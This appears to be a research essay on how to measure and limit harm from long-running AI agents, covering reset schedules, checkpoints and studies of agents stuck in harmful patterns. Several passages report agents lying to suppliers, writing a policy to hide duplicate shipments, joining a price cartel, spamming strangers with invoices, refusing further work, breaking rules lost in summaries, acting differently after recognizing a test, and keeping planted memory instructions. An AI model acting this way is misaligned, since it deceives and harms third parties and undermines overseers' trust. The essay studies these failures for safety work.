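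Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised. This follows from their model, in which "violated" is the only absorbing state, the estimated risk level never goes down, and every level has some chance of moving up. But 171 of the 357 traces ended without a violation, apparently mostly because the agent finished its task. If "finished" were a second absorbing state, the probability of a violation would be below one, and for technical tasks it would be close to 4%. Leaving out that state is the same mistake as treating retired agents as still at work. They do warn that the result applies only to agents that run indefinitely, and they use finite horizons for their predictions.

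Its monitor looks up the chance of a violation within the next few steps, given the task type and current risk level, and raises an alarm if that chance is too high. On 72 test traces, it caught 94.7% of violations, gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe traces. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and raised more false alarms.

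Most of this success may come from knowing the type of task. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling trace from the start, and nothing else, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full data (96.8%) and raised false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe traces (11.7%), about the same as the monitor. However, the rule would interrupt every such task at its first step, whereas the monitor can wait for a sign of risk. It is harder to tell from these results whether the risk levels help predict which data-handling runs go wrong. The data also come almost entirely from one model. The only comparison with another model used 19 traces from Claude Haiku, which belongs to the same family.

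### Choosing a horizon and counting later harms

A fair argument for long-run averages is that they don't require anyone to choose a horizon. That choice can decide which agent looks safer, so a developer who makes it after seeing the data can pick the horizon that gives the result they want. Suppose one agent has a 10% chance of causing a harm on its first day and none afterwards, and another has a 0.1% chance every day. The first agent's chance of causing a harm is 10% over any horizon, while the second's is 3% over 30 days and 22% over 250 days.

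Publishing the whole curve of finite-horizon probabilities removes most of the freedom to choose a horizon. If a contract needs a single number, the contract's length is a natural horizon. Bogdanov and colleagues also report the restricted mean survival time, which is the average number of steps before the event. Runs that outlast the horizon are counted only up to it. For fresh starts in the running example, the restricted mean is about 203 days with a 250-day horizon. This number is easier to grasp than a curve, but it still depends on the horizon.

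Defenders of averages also object that the time to the first harm ignores all later ones, and a better choice of horizon does not answer this objection. *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events* (Schmeller, Erdmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a trial with 1,022 heart-failure patients and 3,016 returns to hospital, as many as 27 for one patient. An analysis of first events would leave out most of these returns.

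For agents, ignoring later harms can even change which repair looks best. The following table applies the repairs from the engineer's example to fresh starts over 250 days:

| Repair | Chance of at least one harm | Expected number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 5.0 |
| Halve the harm in the normal regime | 20% | 4.9 |
| Halve the harm in the trapped regime | 29% | 2.6 |
| Halve the chance of getting trapped | 25% | 2.6 |

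Halving the harm rate inside the trap nearly halves the total harm but leaves the chance of a first harm almost unchanged, because a trapped run will almost certainly cause at least one harm anyway. Halving the harm rate in the normal regime lowers the chance of a first harm but barely changes the total. The chance of a first harm matters more if each harm is the accidental loss of an irreplaceable database, while the total matters more if each is a wrong invoice that somebody can correct.

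Medical trials have produced similar disagreements. According to *Interpreting the PISCES trial on fish oil in hemodialysis patients*, a statin trial in dialysis patients found no clear effect on the time to the first event, but a later analysis of repeated events suggested that treated patients had fewer of them.

Schmeller and colleagues recommend the mean number of events as one easily understood alternative to the time to the first event. They add that it should not be used alone, because a treatment that killed more patients could also reduce the number of hospital visits. Similarly, an agent that its owner shuts down after a week will cause few harms in a year, so a report needs to give both the number of harms and the number of days the agent worked.

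## The case for resets that make one rate valid

The three ways of reporting described so far leave an agent's traps in place. A company can instead return every agent to the same starting state at intervals. No regime then lasts longer than one interval, and every run has the same long-run harm rate, so a single rate is enough.

### Harm per cycle, divided by its length

Suppose a company resets each agent in the four-state example to F after every *L* days, and call the stretch between two resets a cycle. The renewal-reward theorem gives the long-run harm rate as

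(expected number of harms in a cycle) / (expected length of a cycle)

According to LibreTexts' *Renewal reward processes ensemble averages*, the time average of a single run converges to this ratio with probability one. The argument is the same as for the ergodic theorem, with resets replacing the run's own returns to a chosen state.

The expected harm over the first *L* days from F is already known, so the rate is

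0.0209 × [1 − 10(1 − 0.9ᴸ)/*L*]

This is about 0.0073 with a reset every 10 days, 0.0167 with one every 50 days and 0.0205 with one every 500 days. With resets, the formula describes the whole run rather than only its first *L* days, so a 50-day pilot with fresh agents gives an unbiased estimate of the long-run rate under a 50-day schedule.

In *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang (2020) proves more generally that a process that keeps repeating a task from the beginning has exactly one stationary distribution under any policy, as long as the average attempt has finite length. Research on agents that never restart usually has to assume a unique stationary distribution.

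Resets at random times also work. *Deep SPI* (2025) restates the known result that if a process restarts with probability 1 − γ at every step, its stationary distribution is the same as the distribution given by discounting by γ. In the example, a 2% chance of a reset each day (one every 50 days on average) gives a long-run rate of 0.0174. With γ = 0.98, the discounted average harm of a run that is never reset is also 0.0174.

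### A rate that belongs to a schedule

The rate depends on both the agent and its reset schedule. A developer who measures 0.0073 with resets every 10 days cannot quote that rate to a customer who resets every 500 days, because the customer's rate will be nearly three times as high. The developer also has to report the reset interval and the state the agent returns to.

Resets make the rate valid, but they don't necessarily lower it. The odds of ending up in N rather than T are nine to one in every cycle. Frequent resets reduce harm in the example only because days in F are harmless. If each day in F caused a harm with probability 0.5, resetting every 10 days would raise the rate from 0.0209 to about 0.33.

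Even with a harmless F, each reset avoids at most 0.209 harms, the size of the transient part computed for F earlier. If the work lost in each reset outweighs that reduction in harm, frequent resets increase the combined loss from harms and lost work. *Renewal Processes with Costs and Rewards* (2014) treats the similar problem of when to replace a working machine part, given that replacing a failed one costs more.

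Server operators have faced the same trade-off for decades. Garg, Telek and colleagues (1995), in *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net*, describe server software that "ages" with use and eventually fails. In software rejuvenation, operators periodically stop such a program and restart it in a sound state. Dohi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, derives the schedule with the lowest expected cost per unit of time. *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (2018) instead optimizes the schedule for availability, subject to a reliability requirement. In the running example, a company could maximize availability subject to a harm limit of 0.01, and would find that it can wait up to 15 days between resets.

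A customer should also know that, even with resets, the single rate is a poor forecast for one agent in one year. With a 50-day schedule, a run has five cycles in a working year, and about 59% of runs never enter T in that time. A single run would need roughly 1,000 cycles, or 200 working years, before its average typically came within 10% of 0.0167. Resets do help the customer, because no agent stays trapped all year. They reduce the standard deviation of a fresh run's yearly harms from about 14 to about 6.

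### Resets that leave something behind

The calculation holds only if each reset returns the agent to F. Suppose the company clears the conversation every 50 days but keeps the agent's memory, so that each cycle begins in I. The rate is then about 0.080, almost five times as high as with a full reset. Even with a partial reset every 10 days, the rate is 0.035, which is worse than starting agents fresh and never resetting them. The company would have to do partial resets every five days to get a lower rate than with no resets.

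These partial resets, at least, still produce one valid rate, because every cycle begins in the same state. But if the trap lies in the memory, the reset returns the run to T and both closed classes remain. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that a malicious instruction stored in one session could influence an agent in a later one without further action by the attacker. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that shortening or summarizing the memory does not reliably remove such instructions. Smaller repairs, such as re-inserting a rule that an agent lost when its context was summarized, leave even more of the old state.

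Resets restore different things in different software. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore checkpoints of an agent's state. Some restore the conversation and workflow progress, others restore project files, and a third group restores a whole virtual machine with its running programs. Cline, a coding agent among the 12, lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. Restoring a checkpoint generally does not undo changes to outside services, mailboxes or payment systems.

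Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, measured the effect of leaving parts out. Their system lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint, restoring both its context and its files, and adds a note about what it learned from the failed attempt. They tested it with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks:

| What the system restores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Context and files, with a note | 87.8% |
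| Context and files, without a note | 51.2% |
| Files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Context only, with a note | 43.9% |
| Nothing; the agent carries on | 62.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than restoring neither, because the changes from the failed attempt stayed in the files but the context no longer had a record of them.

Because the note is useful, a company has good reason to let its agents keep what they have learned. But if notes accumulate, the twentieth cycle starts in a different state from the first, which makes it hard to get a single valid rate. The evaluator then has to test agents that already carry a typical set of notes, or the company has to limit what they may carry over.

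Returning to the most recent checkpoint is also risky. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe an agent that has an approved version of a document and then saves an edit that fails a check. If a tool call fails next, restoring the latest checkpoint brings back the rejected edit. A trapped agent's latest checkpoint may likewise have been saved after it entered the trap. A reset schedule therefore needs a fixed starting state that somebody has checked.

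### The price in lost progress

A full reset can also throw away good work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Zhuang and colleagues compared three ways of handling a failed check. Agents completed 78.7% of the tasks when they carried on from where they were, 70.8% when they restarted from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts, and 83.1% when they could return to a chosen checkpoint. On one engineering task, an agent restarted 26 times. Each restart recovered some damaged files but discarded finished repairs, and the agent never completed the task.

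In the main set of engineering tasks, agents did better after a full restart than when they carried on, so restarts do not always hurt performance. These experiments interrupted agents in the middle of a job. A company that resets an agent between jobs should lose less, provided it saves the finished work outside the agent's own state.

Repairing a run without restoring a checkpoint is harder. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested 12 models in situations that followed real errors by AI agents, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its attempts without help and 27% with repair guidance. On errors known to be fixable, it averaged 21 model calls per successful recovery with guidance, while Llama-3.3-70B averaged 415 because most of its attempts failed. Even when the researchers made the correction themselves,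 the agent undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. A run can therefore return to the same trouble soon after a repair, much as a run reset to F can enter T again.

### Resetting only when something goes wrong

Fixed schedules interrupt many agents that are working well. An alternative is to reset an agent only when a detector signals a problem. *Proactive management of software aging* (Castelli, Harper and colleagues, 2001) describes both methods for software rejuvenation, with restarts triggered either by signs of aging or by the time since the last restart.

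The simplest detector for the running example is harm itself. Suppose the company resets an agent to F after every harm. Each cycle then contains exactly one harm, and its expected length is the mean time to the first harm, about 910 days. The long-run rate is 1/910, or about 0.0011 per day, far lower than the rate from resetting every 10 days. The company resets a trapped run after about 5 days in T, while a normal run works for 1,000 days after reaching N before its next reset.

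This result barely changes if people overlook harms at random. If they notice only one harm in ten, a trapped run lasts 50 days and a normal one 10,000. The average cycle then contains ten harms instead of one, but is also about ten times as long.

Systematic misses are much worse. Suppose a fifth of traps cause a kind of harm that nobody ever notices, such as a quiet data leak. Each time a run leaves F, it has a 2% chance of entering such a hidden trap, and no reset will ever free it. Runs in N and in the visible traps keep returning to F and facing that chance again, so the hidden trap is the only closed class and every run eventually ends up there.

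| When the company resets a run to F | Long-run harm rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.001 or 0.2, depending on the run |
| Every 50 days | 0.0167 |
| Every 10 days | 0.0073 |
| After every harm | 0.0011 |
| After one harm in ten, noticed at random | 0.0011 |
| After every harm, except in hidden traps | 0.2 |
| After every harm, except in hidden traps, and also every 250 days | about 0.006 |

The long-run rate of 0.2 is also a poor guide to a real deployment, since a run takes about 180 working years on average to enter a hidden trap for good. Only about 2% of runs would be in one in the first year, but they would stay there without the company seeing any sign of it. The last row shows the benefit of adding resets on a fixed schedule, which free even the runs that the detector misses.

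Systematic misses are likely in practice. For example, the meltdown measure of Khanal and colleagues systematically misses the simplest loops. Relying on the agent to report its own errors may not work either. In the customer-service tasks of Dokme and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of runs without repair guidance, but no other model did so in more than 6%.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared several triggers for reviewing an agent's progress and, if necessary, returning it to an earlier state. In simulated science tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3, agents that could request a review themselves completed 73.4% of the tasks, and agents reviewed at fixed intervals completed 74.5%. Agents with both triggers completed 76.8% when the interval adapted to the urgency assigned in the last review, but only 69.0% when the interval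 was fixed. That last version carried out the most reviews, and more returns than the other three, so intervening too often can reduce task completion. The differences between the better versions are small, and the tests measured completed tasks rather than harm.

### Keeping a way back

No schedule or detector can unsend an email that somebody has read or make a leaked secret private again. The theory of safe exploration deals with such irreversible steps by limiting what an agent may do. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of skiers who avoid a slope because the valley below has no lift. They call a policy δ-safe if an agent following it can return to its home state with probability at least δ when recalled at a given, possibly random, time.

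This definition applies to whole policies because the danger of a step depends on how often the agent takes it. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that knowing a way back exists is not enough if nobody knows which way it is. A company with two backups, one of them corrupted, is in the same position if it cannot tell them apart. Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) reports a later test on Martian terrain, in which a simulated rover that ignored the need to return soon had no safe path to its next target.

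Baumann and colleagues use a related condition. They require every state to be escapable, meaning that the agent can get from it to the states where the best policy settles. The best policy then has a single long-run average, even if some policies have several closed classes. A full reset provides such an escape for everything it restores.

Changes that a reset cannot undo have to be prevented. Dokme and colleagues fixed 57 of the 129 errors in their dataset. Another 15 were provably impossible to fix, and the rest were undetermined. In a separate analysis of 30 runs, they could identify exactly when a fix became impossible in nine. In all nine, it became impossible with the erroneous action itself, so even an immediate alarm would have come too late.

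A company can apply this as a design rule by keeping deleted files for a month, holding outgoing messages for an hour, giving agents passwords that expire, and requiring human approval for irreversible steps. Without such measures, an agent with a 0.1% daily chance of leaking a secret has a 22% chance of doing so within 250 days, whether the company resets it every 10 days or never.

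## Do deployed agents get trapped?

Whether it is worth resetting agents or reporting a rate for each regime depends on whether real agents settle into harmful patterns and stay in them, which cannot be determined from the mathematics alone. Good evidence of a trap would have three parts.

1. The agent's behaviour changes, and the change lasts. An agent that leaks one file and then works normally has had an accident, but it has not entered a regime.
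2. Researchers have measured the chance of return and found it low. To do so, they divide the number of times that runs leave the pattern by the number of steps that runs spend in it.
3. Runs from the same start turn out differently. If every run falls into the pattern, a single long-run rate describes them all. If only runs with a certain model or task fall into it, an evaluator can report a rate for each model or task, and luck plays no part.

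If an evaluator watched 1,000 fresh agents from the four-state example for 250 days, about 100 would jump to a harm rate of 0.2, and none of those would leave it in about 24,000 agent-days. The other 900 would have started in exactly the same way. For real agents, there is fairly good evidence that some jump to a higher harm rate while others with the same start do not, but hardly any evidence that those that jump stay there.

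### Rules lost in a summary

A long-running agent eventually fills its context window. The software around it then replaces the older text with a short summary, a step called compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether an agent's standing rules survive compaction. In one example, a company forbids its agent to email anyone outside the company. The agent refuses a request to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer. Later the software summarizes the conversation and leaves out the rule. When the agent gets the same request, it sends the contract.

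Chen built nine scenarios of this kind. Each one starts with a rule, continues with a long stretch of routine work and ends with a request that would break the rule. A program then checks the agent's action, for example by looking at the recipient's address. Seven models went through each scenario three times under each of several conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

The models never broke a rule when they could see the full conversation, but they broke one in 30% of episodes after the conversation was summarized once. That rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Models that never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, because most of the rules prohibit things a helpful assistant would otherwise do.

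The violations came from episodes where the summary had dropped the rule. Across 405 summaries, including some from experiments with deliberate attacks, agents never broke a rule the summary kept, but broke 38% of those it dropped. Three other judge models rechecked 81 episodes. They found no violations in the 18 where the summary kept the rule, and violations in 40% of the 63 where it dropped the rule. These figures fit a two-step chain in which a 78% chance of losing the rule times a 40% chance of then breaking it gives 31%, close to the overall rate.

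When Chen removed the rule from a summary, GLM-5.1 broke it 60% of the time, and when he put it back, the rate returned to zero. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule throughout a long, unsummarized conversation, so the length of the text was not the cause. When the software re-inserted the rule after every summary, violations fell to 0% in all seven models.

The same start led to different outcomes. Each model faced nine scenarios three times, so if every scenario always ended the same way for a given model, that model's total number of violations would be a multiple of three. The published percentages correspond to 16, 0, 8, 16, 5, 11 and 1 violations out of 27. None of the nonzero totals is a multiple of three, so every model that broke any rule had at least one scenario that ended in a violation in some runs but not in others.

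Each episode ends with one request, so persistence can only be inferred. The inference is reasonable because the next summary will be based on a text that no longer contains the rule. In a side experiment with repeated summaries, the violation rate rose from 0% with no summary to 78% after four, as expected if rules disappear and seldom come back. But a deployed agent might reopen the policy document, or a user might repeat the rule, and Chen did not measure how often either happens.

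If this is a trap, the software around the model largely determines how often agents enter it and how easily they leave. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company that replaces its agent's model but keeps the old summarizer could therefore still have the problem. Where the rule is stored also matters. Compaction did not raise violations when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that the software preserves, but raised them by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user and by 45 when it was in the agent's memory.

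The effect also appeared with LangMem, a library that developers already use to manage agents' memory. DeepSeek-V4 broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%. Violations of company-specific rules, such as spending limits, rose by 50 points, while violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6. An agent that has lost a rule thus behaves roughly like one that never had it, which may or may not be dangerous.

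### Whether "meltdown" detects a loop

Khanal and colleagues looked for a "meltdown", which sounds more like a trap. They describe it as a change from coherent work to incoherent behaviour, such as looping over the same tool calls. Their study covered 396 tasks and 23,392 episodes and could have been the largest source of evidence on trapped agents, but its measure misses agents that repeat a single call, among other cases.

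It takes the agent's last five tool calls, finds the share *p* that went to each tool, and computes the entropy −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. The entropy is zero if all five calls went to the same tool and rises as the calls spread over more tools. A meltdown begins at the first step where the entropy is above 1.711 bits and also higher than it was five steps earlier. This is how high it can get:

| Different tools in the last five calls | Highest possible entropy (bits) | Can count as a meltdown? |
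|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 0.97 | No |
| 3 | 1.52 | No |
| 4 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.32 | Yes |

An agent that endlessly edits a file and reruns the same failing test uses only two tools, so it never meets this definition of a meltdown. Sensible work may meet it if the agent uses four tools, for example to list a directory, read a file, search the web and write up the result. The formula also ignores arguments, so repeatedly calling one tool with slightly different arguments would lower the entropy, whereas Khanal and colleagues suggest that this makes it spike.

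This may also explain why the most successful models melt down most often, which Khanal and colleagues call a paradox. On the longest tasks, the meltdown rate was 19% for DeepSeek V3, 13% for MiniMax M2.5, 4% for Kimi K2.5 and zero for the other seven models. The researchers think stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control, but stronger models may just use a wider range of tools.

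The test software also stopped any run that made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps. This saves money, but it ends loops of identical calls before anyone can see whether the agent would have left them.

Khanal and colleagues also argue that agents persist in their errors. Success rates fell faster with task length than they would if errors were independent. Qwen3 30B, for example, completed 75.8% of short tasks. With independent errors, it would have completed about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The researchers conclude that one error tends to lead to others.

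Clustered errors would have the opposite effect, because they leave more runs without any errors. If runs average one error each, about 37% have none when errors are independent, but 90% have none when one run in ten gets stuck and makes ten errors. A success rate that falls faster than expected suggests that the error rate rises during a task, or just that longer tasks are harder.

### Derailed vending machines

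An older test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gives much clearer examples of lasting breakdowns. Language models ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent began with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and set its own prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and each model had five runs from the same start.

The outcomes varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final total, $2,218 in cash and stock, but at least one of its five runs sold nothing. Every model had some runs that derailed.

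The trouble often began when an agent assumed that its order had arrived by the morning of the promised delivery date, tried to stock the machine and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. But in one run, a Sonnet agent declared the business closed, found that it was still being charged the daily fee, tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime, and then refused to do any more work.

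Another agent, running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived. It threatened the supplier with legal action every day, shortening the notice it gave from 30 days to one second. If the supplier had been a real person, this would have been close to a full example of a trapped regime, with a harm on each day it lasted.

In one run, o3-mini began to describe its tool calls instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. The model may have been imitating its own failed messages, which would make the pattern sustain itself. A full context window does not seem to have caused the breakdowns, since Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its window had filled.

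Backlund and Petersson write that derailed runs rarely recovered, but they do not count the recoveries. At least one run did recover. Its agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it found the date on an old delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales. An evaluator who had stopped this run at message 1,000 would probably have recorded it as permanently stuck.

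### What 2026 models do instead

Breakdowns of this kind seem to have become uncommon in the best models. *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor test from Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson developed the original, lasts a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. According to a comment quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, Andon Labs had already concluded that the best models no longer struggled with long-term coherence.

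Weaker models may still get stuck. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.7 ended with an average of $10,537 and the earlier Grok 4.3 with only $35, though both started with $500. Grok 4.3 must have lost nearly everything in most of its runs, but either getting stuck or consistently bad judgement could have caused this.

The published scores are averages over five or six runs, which are too few to reliably find an uncommon trap. If a trap caught one run in ten, all six runs would avoid it 53% of the time.

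The problem with newer models is often misconduct by agents that are otherwise working well. In the September 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, told a new supplier that it had been paying about 21% less than it really had. Grok 4.7 went further and wrote in its own notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

A written policy could plausibly trap an agent, since each later reading can renew the behaviour. Instructions that attackers plant in an agent's memory can persist in the same way, but here the agent wrote the instruction itself. Testing whether this is a trap would require deleting the policy from some copies of the agent, leaving it in others, and comparing their behaviour over the following months. It would also require knowing how often an agent drops such a policy unprompted.

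Some of the misconduct looks like a fixed trait of the model. In a version of the evaluation where agents compete, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times but never took part. Such behaviour, however bad it is, fails the third part of the test because it doesn't depend on luck.

Models can also recognize that they are in a simulation, and this problem grows as they improve. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the vending test and remembered details from the original paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and a customer's complaint were part of the test. It placed small, cautious orders and came twelfth. Its conduct during the simulated year may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real vending machine.

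Tests with real money avoid some of this. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents $300 and an unrestricted computer and told it to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of that time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. This is a lasting pattern, but it does little harm.

Two other agents came closer to a harmful regime, because they found a new way to send unsolicited messages each time they met an obstacle. The agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent unsolicited emails until it reached its provider's limit, then bought a second email service and used that until the service blocked it. It then sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, because the payment company would deliver those by email. The agent running on Grok 4.5 sent job seekers so much spam that one complained in public, and it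 also turned to invoices when it reached its limit.

Bottleneck Labs was right to stop both runs, but this means we do not know how long they would have continued. Each model had only one run, so we also cannot tell whether a second Qwen agent would have done the same. Financial results alone do not help much either, because an agent can lose money by getting stuck or by having a poor business idea. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 real businesses run by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all 15 have lost money.

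### Errors as absorbing states

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) makes the strongest claim about permanence: "errors behave as absorbing states". Mittal tested nine models on tasks of 2 to 32 steps and analyzed 10,664 runs. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through a run. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered after an error, but gives no recovery rate.

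Some of her tasks make errors permanent by design. In Cipher, the agent applies a series of edits to a short string. One wrong edit spoils every later version of the string, even if the agent makes all the remaining edits correctly, so a permanent error doesn't show that the agent itself is stuck. In Refchain, where the agent follows a variable through a series of assignments and reports its final value, the strongest models declined much more slowly. SafetyDrift has a similar limitation, because its labels never let a run leave the "violated" state.

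Results on Mittal's most realistic task give some reason to doubt the claim. The agent must look up each link in a hidden chain to find the next. If errors were permanent and equally likely at every link, a chain of 16 links could not be easier than a chain of four. Yet Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 7% of the time with four links and 33% with 16. These percentages appear to come from about 15 attempts each, so the increase may be due to chance.

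Mittal's projections for longer tasks do not follow from her formula. She estimates an average reliability of 0.61 per step and says that success over *H* steps is 0.61 to the power *H*. This gives about 2% for eight steps and practically zero for a hundred, but she reports 42% and 24%, respectively. No single reliability would produce both figures, since 42% at eight steps requires about 0.90 per step and 24% at a hundred steps requires about 0.986.

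Mittal may have calculated the success rate separately for each model and task and then averaged the results. At a hundred steps, a few easy model-task pairs would then keep the average up even though all the others had fallen to zero. If so, her projections have the same problem as a pooled harm rate.

Her models, which include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of Llama 3, are also old by the standards of late 2026. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 3,100 runs from newer models, GPT-5 variants and Claude models, and finds that failures of planning and memory become dominant as tasks grow longer. In one example, the system refuses an agent's command for lack of permission, but the agent does not notice and continues as if the command had worked. Such a false belief could last a long time, but the study classifies failures by cause, not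 duration.

### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

Real language models can get stuck in a harmless cycle that resembles the running example's trap, where safe and harmful days alternate. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The models settled into switching between two versions, so each new paraphrase closely resembled the one from two rounds before.

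Wang and colleagues measured this as one minus the average edit distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier. Edit distance here is the share of characters that would have to change to turn one text into the other. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama3-70B scored 0.60. A model that repeated the same sentence every time would also score 1, so the score alone does not prove a cycle. Comparing every round with every other gives better evidence. The even rounds resemble one another, as do the odd rounds, but the two groups differ.

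The cycles continued even when the researchers switched at random among four prompts, alternated between four models, or made the models' choices more random. They also appeared in other tasks that a model can undo, such as translating a text into another language and back.

In each round, the researchers generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one, which removes most of the randomness. A process with no randomness and a finite number of possible texts must eventually repeat itself, so it is not very surprising that the models did. The main finding is that the cycle is so short and that the models reach it within a few rounds.

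An agent that keeps rewriting its own notes or plan is doing something like repeated paraphrasing, so it might fall into similar cycles. But the experiment did not involve agents or harm, so it does not show that any agent's harm rate alternates.

### The missing experiment

The following table grades the main studies on the three parts of the test.

| Study | Lasting change in behaviour | Chance of return | Different outcomes from the same start |
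|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Inferred | Not measured without re-inserting the rule | Yes |
| Khanal and colleagues | Not shown | Not measured | Not shown for meltdowns |
| Backlund and Petersson | Yes, for up to 1,300 messages | Not measured; at least one run recovered | Yes |
| Bottleneck Labs | Yes, for hours or days | Not measured; staff stopped two runs | Not tested |
| Mittal | Yes, but partly by design of the tasks | "Rarely", with no rate | Yes |
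| Wang and colleagues (paraphrasing) | Yes, for up to 15 rounds | Low under changed prompts and models, with no rate | Not tested |

Return rates may be missing partly because few researchers work on such questions. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed research on agents with long tasks. Their first search found 1,419 relevant papers, but they placed only ten in the category for theories of failure, reliability and the oversight of long-running agents. The true number is higher, because they sorted papers largely by keyword and found more with a targeted search, but the imbalance is large.

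To fill this gap, researchers could copy one agent, with its files, memory and accounts, into 200 identical simulated workplaces and let each copy work for a simulated year. Before starting, they would define which patterns of behaviour count as harmful and how long an agent must behave normally to count as having left one. They would not stop runs that loop or remind agents of forgotten rules. For each run, they would record every entry into a harmful pattern, every exit, and the harms in between. A second set of 200 runs, with memory inherited from an earlier deployment, would show how much the results depend on the agent's starting state.

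They could also learn more from each run that seemed trapped by saving its complete state and starting 50 new copies from it. If 40 of the copies recovered within a month, the original run had merely been unlucky. If none did, the state would be hard to leave. They could then estimate the chance of recovery directly, without waiting for many separate runs to fall into the same pattern.

Any large developer could afford 200 runs. By Andon Labs' figures, a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 costs about $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so 200 runs would cost about $21,000 with Sol or $162,000 with Astra. The test would need changes, because it scores profit and newer models may recognize it. But it already has most of what is needed: a fixed start, a long horizon, persistent memory, and other parties whom an agent can harm.

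## Are traps permanent or only slow to leave?

The trap in the four-state example is permanent by definition, but a general argument holds that a language model's own behaviour cannot trap it permanently. A model computes the probability of each possible next token with a function called softmax, which never gives exactly zero. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) note in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that every finite text therefore has some chance of coming next, whatever came before. An agent stuck in T might, on any given day, write the command that deletes its bad notes. If it can do that, T is not a closed class, and the agent is only slow to leave.

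### What full sampling rules out

This argument relies on a result that Lee and Ryu proved in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) and also used in their 2026 paper. All policies that give every action some probability have the same closed classes, which depend only on the environment. This is because, under such a policy, a run can move from one state to another exactly when at least one action can cause that move.

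Both papers analyze training algorithms for finite decision processes, so applying the result to deployed agents is an inference. The inference treats any text the model could write in one turn as an action, and it assumes that the software samples from all tokens and that the number of states is finite. Under these assumptions, only something outside the model, such as a file the agent can read but not edit, can make a trap permanent.

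A positive probability of leaving T can still be too small to matter. Suppose an agent can leave only by writing one particular 20-token command, and has a 1% chance of writing each token when it is needed. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. At a billion attempts per second, leaving would take about 10³¹ seconds on average, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

The same problem affects the proof by Zekri and colleagues that the prompt stops mattering in the long run. Their bound on the prompt's remaining influence is multiplied by 1 − 2ε each time the model fills its context window with new tokens, where ε is the chance of the least likely change from one full window to another. That chance can't be larger than one divided by the number of possible windows, or about 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸ for GPT-3, so the bound barely shrinks until the model has written more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ tokens.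 The prompt's influence may fade much faster in real models, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

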